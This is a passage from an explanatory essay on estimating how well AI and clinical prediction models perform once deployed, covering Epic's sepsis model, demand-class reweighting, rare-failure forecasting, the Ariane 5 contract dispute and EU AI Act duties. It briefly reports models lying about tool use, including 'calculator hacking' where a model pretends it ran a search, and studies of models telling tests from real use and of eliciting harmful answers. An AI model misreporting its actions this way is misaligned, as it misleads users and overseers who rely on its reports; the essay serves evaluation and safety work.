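Hospitals had this problem earlier, with a much simpler kind of AI. Epic, which makes patient-record software, supplied hospitals with a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression formula with fixed coefficients. Every hospital therefore ran the same program on its own patients.

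Researchers usually judge sepsis prediction models by the *area under the curve*, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half what Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

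Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, one covering nine hospital systems, with 922,754 patients in total. The pooled figure was 0.65, and chance could explain almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some hospitals got the performance Epic had advertised, but a hospital could not tell from Epic's figures whether it would be one of them.

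A difference in how common sepsis is cannot explain the lower figures, because the area under the curve does not depend on it. It does affect the share of alerts that are correct. In Michigan, about 7% of stays involved sepsis, and 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had it. If sepsis were twice as common and the model flagged the same proportions of patients with and without it, nearly a quarter of alerts would be correct. A hospital can calculate this effect, but it has to test the model on its own patients to measure a drop in the area under the curve.

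Epic released a second version in 2022, which is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and the model raised many alerts, most of them false. The study advises each hospital to validate the model locally. Because local training produces a different model at each site, the second version's better results are not evidence that one hospital's figures apply to another.

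### Results that did carry over

Another Epic model, which predicts unplanned readmissions, held up much better at new hospitals. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.73 from one site, and the pooled value in the same meta-analysis was 0.70 across five outside studies with 145,595 patients. Results again differed between sites, and three of the studies had a significant risk of bias. Still, a hospital that expected a result close to Epic's figure would usually have been about right. The two models came from the same company and were used in similar hospitals, so neither the supplier nor the general type of change is enough to predict which result will hold up.

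For general-purpose models, the clearest evidence that test results carry over comes from Laban's experiment, which reworded tasks and rearranged them into bulleted lists. This lowered the smallest models' scores by 8–14% but left several of the strongest models almost unaffected. The result supports the expectation that a capable model will still perform well when a task is worded differently, provided it has all the information at once.

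The original scores also predicted which models would do best in conversation, even though they greatly overstated how well. On the five tasks with results for all 15 models, ranking the models by average score gives nearly the same order for the original instructions as for the conversations. The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship. The same four models ranked highest in both. The prediction can be much weaker for a single task. On calls to software tools, the correlation is 0.54, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 15 points ahead of the small model Llama 3.1 8B with the original instructions to 9 points behind it in conversation.

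Chen's 2026 results are more encouraging about absolute scores. Once models had been trained on incomplete requests, their single-message scores predicted their scores in conversation to within about 8%. The gap therefore came from how developers had trained the models. Developers can sometimes train away a difference between testing and use, but only if they know about it.

### What changed in each experiment

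The experiments differ in whether the mix of demands, the failure rate within a class or the definition of success changed:

| Comparison | Mix of demands | Failure rate within a class | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cases, then the public asking (Bean) | Same | Rose, as users left out symptoms | Changed, from the model's answer to the person's |
| Physicians with a model, compared with the model alone | Same | Depends on which advice physicians accept | Changed in the same way |
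| One message, then several (Laban) | Same | Rose sharply | Same |
| Original text, then a bulleted list (Laban) | Same | Rose slightly, mainly for small models | Same |
| One message, then several, after training (Chen) | Same | Rose slightly or not at all | Same |
| Provider adapter, then standard harness (ARC-AGI-3) | Same | Rose sharply, because the software changed | Same |
| Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals | Changed | Probably rose | Varied between studies |
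| Epic's readmission model at other hospitals | Changed | Rose slightly at most | Much the same |

The sepsis row is the least certain. A lower area under the curve could mean that the model did worse on the same kinds of patient, or that the new hospitals had more patients of a kind it had always handled badly. Doctors also have several definitions of sepsis, and the studies used three different alert thresholds. Some studies judged the model by a patient's highest score during a stay, and others by every score it produced.

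Part of the gap in Bean's study comes from the change in the definition of success. When the model named the right condition and the participant ignored it, the model had succeeded by the standard of the direct test. Someone deploying a medical chatbot for the public should count that as a failure, because the patient leaves with the wrong idea about their condition.

Most of the large drops are within-class changes, which rescaling for a new usage profile cannot correct. This does not show that changes in the mix of tasks are rare or harmless, because researchers who want a fair comparison keep the tasks, and therefore the mix, the same. The usage studies show that the mix does change, but they do not measure failures.

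When an experiment measures both conditions, a deployer can also calculate the effect of a change within a demand class. On four of Laban's tasks, GPT-4o failed on 7% of complete instructions and 41% of those that arrived in pieces. A deployer can treat these as two demand classes. If half of its users' requests arrive in pieces, the weighted sum gives a failure probability of 24%, more than three times the 7% from the standard test.

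## Estimating a model's reliability in a particular deployment

The weighted sum that combined GPT-4o's failure rates on two demand classes works for a whole deployment with any number of classes. Estimating a model's reliability this way takes seven steps:

1. Decide what counts as one demand and what counts as a failure in this use.
2. Collect a random sample of the demands. Before launch, records of the same work done by people can stand in for it.
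3. Group the demands into classes that should each be about equally difficult throughout.
4. Test the model on each class, or use the provider's results if they are broken down by class.
5. Multiply each class's failure rate by its share of the use, and add up the results.
6. Run more tests on classes that are rare in the tests but common or costly in the use.
7. After launch, keep checking a random sample of demands.

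### Deciding what counts as a failure

Zhao illustrates the first step with a model that answers customers' billing questions. Each demand is a whole billing dispute, which ends when the model answers it, hands it to a person or reaches a message limit, or when the customer gives up. The deployer has to decide beforehand whether a handover counts as a success. If handovers always count, a model could get a perfect score by handing over every dispute.

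In this example, serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and false reports that a dispute is resolved. The deployer will accept the model only if the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is below 2.5% of disputes. The estimated rate from the tests is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the deployer should not accept the model yet. Twelve failures in about 670 independent disputes would produce those figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the deployer would need about 1,400 disputes in all to bring the bound below 2.5%. It should fix that number in advance, because stopping as soon as the bound falls below the limit gives a bad model many chances to pass.

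Few deployers can pay experts to check thousands of answers, so many use a second model as a judge. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 20%, the judge flags 17.6% of answers, which is close to the true rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, it flags 2.4%, and most of those flags are false alarms. Experts therefore need to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers so the deployer can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them.

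### Reweighting a provider's results

Suppose a provider has run 10,000 tests on questions about insurance, and 108 of them failed. Its published failure rate is 1.08%. An insurance broker that specialises in complicated claims wants to use the model, and its demands are split very differently:

| Demand class | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of broker's demands | Expected failures per 1,000 demands |
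|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a term | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 20% | 1 |
| Summarising a policy | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| Deciding whether a policy covers a claim | 950 | 38 | 4% | 30% | 12 |
| Dividing a claim between several policies | 50 | 10 | 20% | 30% | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 108 | 1.08% | 100% | 75 |

The broker should expect the model to fail on about 7.5% of demands, seven times the published rate. If failures are independent, the chance of handling ten demands without a failure is 46%, compared with 90% for the provider's mix.

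Most of this estimate depends on the ten failures in 50 tests of the last class. The 95% confidence interval for that class's failure rate runs from about 10% to 34%. Even if the other three rates are exactly right, the broker's overall failure rate could be from about 4.5% to 11.6%.

Some models are much more sensitive than others to the mix of questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o got 90.9% right on one set and 55.2% on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. If the second set's share of use rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's weighted failure rate rises from 13% to 41%, but Claude's only from 11% to 15%. A deployer unsure of its future mix therefore has a reason to prefer a model with consistent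 results, perhaps even one with a slightly lower average. These mixes were hypothetical, and GPT-4o's low score is odd, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82% on the same questions.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, applies similar weighting to human crash rates so that they reflect where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 in its centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles, so a driverless fleet with 3.5 looks worse. But if the fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same split would average 4.8, so the fleet is safer. The adjustment cannot correct for differences within an area, such as when a fleet avoids the most difficult junctions.

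### Where extra tests help most

The uncertainty in the weighted sum comes from each class in proportion to the square of its share of use, divided by its number of tests. If the tests are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i^2\,q_i(1-q_i)}{n_i}$$

For the broker, the last class contributes almost 99% of this variance. Suppose the broker can run 450 more tests. If it runs them all on that class and 20% still fail, the interval for the class narrows to about 17–24%, and the overall range to about 6.5–8.6%. If it divides them in the provider's proportions, only two or three fall in the last class and the range hardly changes.

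Testing priorities can change when some failures cost more than others. Suppose a wrong decision about cover costs the broker £500 on average, a wrong division between policies £50, and any other mistake £5. Decisions about cover then account for 16% of the failures but two-thirds of the expected cost, so most of the extra tests should go to them.

The intervals are too narrow if the tests are not independent. Zhao warns that demands may share a customer, an incident or a retrieved document, and a document that confuses the model once may confuse it repeatedly. If the tests come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ tests count as only about

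$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the provider's 50 tests of the last class consisted of five questions about each of ten claims, with a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same claim. They would count as about 17 independent tests.

### Harder demands with the same label

Reweighting cannot correct for changes within a class. Suppose the provider tested decisions about cover on clean text, but the broker's customers send photographs of letters with pages missing. If the model gets 12% of these decisions wrong instead of 4%, the broker's overall failure rate is 9.9%, not 7.5%. Running a hundred times as many tests on clean text would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

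Differences much smaller than a missing page can matter. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the usual effect, and all the models tested were fairly small. Still, two requests that a person would put in the same class can have very different failure probabilities.

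The broker can check for such a difference by testing a random sample of its own demands from each important class. If 12 of 100 decisions about cover fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 6–20%, which excludes the provider's 4%, so the broker should use its own figure. A small deployer can usually find 100 demands, but it may struggle to find someone with the time and expertise to grade the answers.

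### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried using conversations with existing models to predict how a new one will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. They used a grading model to check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

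The first comparison was between the simulation and OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

It was harder for the simulation to improve on the assumption that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed most, but nobody knows before a release which those will be. A deployer that has measured the old version's failure rate therefore has a reasonable first estimate for the new one, and a simulation is mainly useful for warning of large changes.

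The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and his colleagues found the cause by running GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones even though the demands were exactly right, so the simulated software did not match the product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anyone copying the method should therefore run the new model with the same instructions, tools and settings that customers will get.

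Tools make this difficult, because an untested model should not send real emails or change live files. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated runs, and mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the figure was only 11.6%.

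Tests built this way are also harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests.

OpenAI says the technique could be used for any property of a deployed model, which would include ordinary mistakes. The broker could use it whenever the provider releases a new version, by replaying old questions through its own software. The broker would need permission to reuse customers' conversations, and records that include the files and instructions the model saw. If 5,000 independent replays produced no serious failure, the broker could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of serious failures is below about 1 in 1,700 for the old mix of demands.

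Before launch, a deployer has no such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used five OpenAI models to rerun about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the public WildChat collection. For the three models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of about 3 of the real rates on average. The predictions were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents. WildChat is therefore a reasonable starting point for a general chatbot, but the broker would probably find few questions in it about dividing a claim between insurers.

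### Failures too rare for a sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. A model may refuse a dangerous request many times and then comply, so they look at how often it complies when the same request is repeated. They call this rate the request's *elicitation probability*, and they can measure it even if the model refused the first time.

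A few requests usually account for most of the risk. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it tends to follow a power law,

$$-\log_{10} Q(n) = K n^{-c}$$

where $K$ and $c$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000 ($10^{-3}$). A tenfold increase in $n$ has multiplied the exponent by three-quarters, from 4 to 3. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.25 and then 1.69. The forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 requests is therefore about $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%, although no request in the test came near that.

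In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings. About a third of the forecasts across all settings were too low and so understated the risk. Each forecast used only ten data points, so a few unusual requests can change the result a lot.

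The method also assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same usage profile, so it predicts the effect of more requests but not of different ones. It can require a lot of computation too. When the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities by repetition, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, at least a million in total. Elsewhere they avoided most of this computation by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, but a deployer may not have access to those probabilities.

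Two later methods reduce the number of answers needed. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of an answer. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

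*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary access to the model. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, tries variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models produce needlessly long output. But the prompts are strings of words generated by a formula, so the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

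The broker may not need any of these methods. If it handles 200 demands a day, it would expect a 1-in-10-million failure about once in 137 years. A provider with a billion demands a day would expect a hundred a day. Providers are therefore in the best position to do this work, and they also have the access and computing power for it.

### Confidence from limited early operation

Tests can miss problems that appear only in service, so many organisations start with a small deployment and expand it if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) calculate how much further a fleet of self-driving vehicles can operate, given its safe record so far, before the chance of an accident becomes too high, rather than trying to prove that the accident rate is extremely low.

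They begin with an initial probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all, and make the most pessimistic assumption about how it behaves if it does have one. After a period without an accident, they calculate how much further operation is at least 95% likely to be free of accidents too. If that is $k$ times the past operation and the fleet's size stays constant, it also lasts $k$ times as long. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from zero, its total operation increases with the square of time. The operation up to the end of the safe period must be $k+1$ times the past operation, so the safe period lasts

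$$\sqrt{k+1}-1$$

times as long as the period so far. The results depend heavily on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Safe period with a constant fleet, as a multiple of the time so far | Safe period with a growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With 92% initial confidence, a year without an accident supports five more years of operation for a constant fleet, but only about 17 months for a growing one. With 50% initial confidence, the same year supports less than three more months, even if the fleet does not grow.

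The method does not suit the broker's ordinary mistakes, which it expects on 7.5% of demands. Also, no one could be 92% confident that a large language model has no faults. Bishop and colleagues have the same difficulty with driving software that relies on machine learning, so they base the confidence on a simple safety monitor that engineers can check thoroughly, such as one that brakes for obstacles. The broker's equivalent might be a short program that blocks any payment a person has not approved.

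Suppose the broker is 92% confident in that program and handles 200 demands a day for 30 days without an improper payment. Those 6,000 demands support relying on the program for another 30,000. If the broker then expands to 2,000 demands a day, it will reach that limit in 15 days and should then recalculate. The argument would no longer hold after a single improper payment.

The broker also has to keep the system and the kind of use the same throughout, so a new model version restarts the count unless the broker can show that the new version is no worse. If staff check every answer during the trial, the broker should count their corrections as failures of the model. Otherwise it will repeat AECL's mistake with the Therac-20, whose interlocks had hidden its software errors.

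Checks after launch are still necessary even when the model does not change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the models' instructions.

The broker could grade 100 randomly chosen demands every week and investigate if 13 or more fail. With a true failure rate of 7.5%, fewer than one week in twenty would produce a false alarm. If the rate doubled, each weekly check would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the increase. The broker should also record the class of each demand, because a change in the mix of classes calls for reweighting, while more failures within a class call for new tests.

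## Stating the conditions of use and passing them on

A provider could save deployers some of the work of estimating a model's reliability by stating the conditions under which its own results hold. Nobody had done this for Ariane 5's navigation unit, and Lions and his colleagues thought that stating the unit's limits would have exposed the mismatch with the new trajectory.

Three of the Board's recommendations deal with this kind of information:

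- **R4:** hold a software qualification review for each item of equipment that contains software, and make every restriction on the equipment's use explicit to the reviewers.
- **R10:** include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.
- **R12:** give the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as the code, and keep the two consistent.

Under R4, suppliers tell the launcher's engineers what their equipment cannot do, and under R10, the engineers tell suppliers what the flight will be like. Someone needs both pieces of information to see a mismatch. R12 preserves the reasoning behind a limit so that engineers can check it again for another rocket.

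A declaration is also more useful when it refers to quantities its readers can check. "The horizontal bias must fit in 16 bits" would have been true, but few people planning a flight would have known the value of this internal result. They could have compared a maximum horizontal velocity with the planned trajectory, but the designers had never done the analysis needed to state that maximum. Much of the benefit of a declaration may come from doing that analysis.

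### The dispute over preconditions

Programmers can also write such limits into the code. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, the online version of *Put it in the contract*, called the loss of Ariane 5 a "reuse specification error" and recommended that every reusable piece of software carry a contract. A *precondition* states what must be true whenever another part of the program calls a routine. A *postcondition* states what the routine then guarantees. Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, has both built in. They suggested that the routine that failed should have begun like this:

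```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER is
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They saw three ways this might have helped. The computer could have checked the precondition during tests. It could also have checked it in flight, although the limit on processor load would probably have ruled that out. Most importantly, reviewers would have compared every call with its precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 did not satisfy this one. They answered "probably yes" to the question of whether contracts would have prevented the crash.

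Garlington (1997) disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, and he pointed out two mistakes in the example itself. The example takes an integer as input, but the unit failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the error would have occurred before the check. It also has no lower limit, although a value below −32,768 would overflow as well. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but they support his point that a programmer who misjudges a limit may also misstate it.

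His other objections are harder to answer. Reviewers needed the Ariane 5 flight path to see that the precondition would fail, and the partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the specification. Tests with Ariane 4 data would have satisfied the precondition. Jézéquel and Meyer also did not explain what the unit should do if the check failed in flight. The unit's specification required a shutdown after any such error, so a failed check would have stopped both units just as the failed conversion did.

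Garlington concluded that contracts were not necessary either. An integrated test would have exposed the fault, because it appeared on a normal flight and testers could hardly have overlooked a complete shutdown. He added that engineers who spend time writing and reviewing contracts have less time for other safety work.

Ladkin's 1998 review of the dispute agreed with parts of both arguments. He classed the accident as a requirements error, which is closer to Garlington's view, but he considered it good practice to write down the range each conversion assumes. He also wanted to require programmers to state when they leave an error unhandled, so that safety assessors would see the decision, though he admitted that assessors might still skim over it.

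Jézéquel and Meyer's "probably yes" was too strong. A precondition would have given Ariane 5's engineers something to check, but they could not have checked it without the trajectory. Contracts would have had a much better chance of working if the project had already followed R10. Jézéquel and Meyer are still right that a reused component needs a written statement of its assumptions, and the Board and Ladkin both supported that.

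Garlington's integrated test was the surest way to find this fault, but a test covers only the conditions that somebody thinks to simulate. A written limit can also warn about later uses if it is specific. For example, an instruction to restart the Patriot at least every eight hours would have been more useful than the Army's warning about "very long run times".

### What a precondition for a model could be

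A computer can check whether each input meets a numerical precondition. It can also check some conditions on the use of a general-purpose model. For example, software can reject a request that is too long, a file in the wrong format or a call to an untested version of the model.

Deployers often need to know something different, such as whether a model is suitable for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) by untrained users. No program can check this condition by examining a message. In Bean's experiment, members of the public left out important symptoms, and a message that omits a symptom can look exactly like one from a person without it. The condition also depends on what users do with the answer, which the model receives no information about.

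Many useful conditions fall between these two extremes:

| Condition | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The request is typed text below a maximum length | Every request | Whether the text contains the important facts |
| Fewer than 1% of requests concern children | A classified random sample of requests | Whether users always mention that the patient is a child |
| Only nurses use the system | Whether the account belongs to a nurse | Whether the nurse gives it a complete description |
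| A doctor reviews every recommendation | Whether a doctor approved it | How carefully the doctor read it |

The condition in the second row concerns the usage profile, so no single request can violate it. Suppose a provider has no test results for questions about children. A deployer that samples 300 of its own requests at random and finds none about children can be 95% confident that such questions make up less than about 1% of its requests. Even if the model got all of them wrong, they would then add less than about one percentage point to its failure probability. The deployer has to repeat the check from time to time because the mix of requests changes.

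### Partial substitutes

The simplest substitute for a precondition is a list of intended uses. Such a list is quick to write and can rule out the worst mismatches, but its categories tend to be broad. "Summarising legal documents", for example, covers both summaries a student reads to study and summaries a lawyer uses in a court filing.

Test results for each demand class are more useful, because a deployer can reweight them for its own mix. The provider should state the number of tests and failures in each class, what it counted as a failure, and the instructions, tools and settings it used. Without the number of tests, an insurance broker could not tell whether a failure rate of 20% came from 10 failures in 50 tests or 1,000 in 5,000. The provider should also describe the test inputs, so that the broker can check whether they included any like the ones its customers send, such as photographs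 of documents with pages missing.

An input filter tries to keep untested demands away from the model. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests fall outside the tested classes. The filter catches 90% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the others, and everything it stops goes to a person:

| Requests | Sent to the model | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in tested classes | 855 | 45 |
| 100 in untested classes | 10 | 90 |
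| Total | 865 | 135 |

The untested share of the model's work falls from 10% to about 1.2%, and the worst-case bound on its failure probability falls by nearly nine percentage points. However, staff have to handle 135 requests, and the model could have taken a third of them.

The filter's catch rate is also a test result that depends on a usage profile. If the filter catches only half of the untested requests in the new use, the rest make up 5.5% of what reaches the model. Deployers therefore need to test the filter on their own requests too.

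Restricting a model's tools limits the damage from a wrong answer, though it does not make the answers more accurate. A model without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever customers ask. This limit still holds when the usage profile changes, provided no other part of the system acts on the model's output without a check. The hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 protected patients from software errors in the same way.

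Ariane 5's navigation unit had no safe way to stop in flight, and the rocket's designers could not easily have avoided this problem. A model can often pass an unsuitable request to a person, although this causes a delay and requires trained staff with enough time. A triage service with no nurse on duty at night has no one to pass requests to, so its deployer may have to send doubtful cases straight to emergency care. The fallback also does not help with requests that neither the filter nor the model flags as unsuitable.

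### What Anthropic tells deployers

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos. This lets Anthropic enforce a condition on who uses Mythos, because it can vet organisations before they send any requests. The previous version had the same arrangement, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the safeguards stop Fable from doing certain tasks in these areas. A security company should therefore test the form it will use.

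The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, is arranged mainly by type of danger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's chapters, which include biological threats, cybersecurity, harmful requests and the safety of agents. One part covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. This is directly relevant to a broker whose model reads customers' documents. But the broker also needs to know how often the model divides a claim wrongly between insurers, and cannot work that out from results on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

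Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, comes closer to the declaration the Ariane Board wanted because it describes how the model behaves. It warns that the model differs from earlier ones and covers problems such as stopping before a task is finished or handling instructions developers wrote for older models. Because it tells readers to start with the section that matches what they observe, it is better suited to fixing a deployment than to deciding whether to begin one.

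Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows high-risk uses, such as interpreting a person's symptoms for triage, under certain conditions. A qualified person must review each high-risk recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. A company would not meet these conditions if it gave untrained members of the public a triage chatbot whose advice no qualified person reviews.

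The policy is clearer than a general list of intended uses, but its effect depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. If they resisted wrong advice as often as the 46 physicians did when their own first answer was right, review would reduce a 4% failure rate to 1.4%, or to 2.6% if a citation seemed to support the advice. A deployer should measure how many mistakes its own reviewers catch.

Anthropic asks for stronger safeguards on equipment that could injure someone. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on speed, force, temperature, dose and similar quantities.

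The policy also warns that Anthropic's products "may not be suitable for all use cases". This warning is no more specific than the Army's about long run times, although Anthropic could hardly list every unsuitable use of a general-purpose model.

These conditions also change. An archived version of the policy made Anthropic's business customers responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what they gave consumers. In a later update, Anthropic clarified that the high-risk requirements applied only to output for consumers, not between businesses. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It covers both advice to individuals and decisions about them. A lender that uses Claude only in its back office may now have to add a qualified reviewer, even if neither its software nor its use has changed.

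### Duties under the EU AI Act

A usage policy is a contract that the provider writes and can change. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties to pass information on. It uses "deployer" only for an organisation that uses an AI system. A company that builds a system on someone else's model, such as a broker that builds its own claims tool, is called a "downstream provider".

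In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the duties of model providers in place. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
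|---|---|---|
| Give downstream providers documentation about a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Model provider | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Take on a provider's duties after changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk (Article 25) | Company that changes the purpose | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
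| Help the new provider to comply (Article 25) | Original system provider | Same dates |
| Agree in writing what information and access a supplier will give (Article 25) | Provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers | Same dates |

The European Commission's *Article 53* already requires model providers to supply documentation that gives downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to meet their own legal obligations. Providers of freely licensed open models are exempt, unless their models are powerful enough to be classed under the Act as posing systemic risks.

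The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the documentation, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can be part of, the acceptable use policies, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training and testing data. A computer can check the maximum input size as a precondition, much as Jézéquel and Meyer recommended. But the list doesn't require failure rates, either overall or for particular kinds of use.

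Providers must record their evaluation results, but in a separate technical file that they give to the authorities on request. A downstream provider could reasonably argue from Article 53 that it cannot have a good understanding of a model's limitations without some test results, but Annex XII does not settle the point.

Model providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, is meant to help downstream providers integrate models and meet their obligations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

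The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the legal provider of a system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital that adapts a general chatbot for this purpose will have to meet the requirements for a provider once the rules apply. The original provider will have to tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. These duties are close to what R4 required of equipment suppliers.

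Under Article 25, however, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Ariane Board wanted suppliers to declare limits so that engineers could compare them with the new use. This exception gives providers a reason to publish a blanket exclusion instead, which contains far less information. A policy like Anthropic's, which permits high-risk uses under conditions, would probably not count as such an exclusion.

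The exception does not cover the separate duty to make a written agreement with suppliers. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. In the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a supplier of an AI model must agree with the provider of a high-risk system on the information, technical access and other help it will supply. The parties could specify test results for each demand class in this agreement, but the Act does not require them to.

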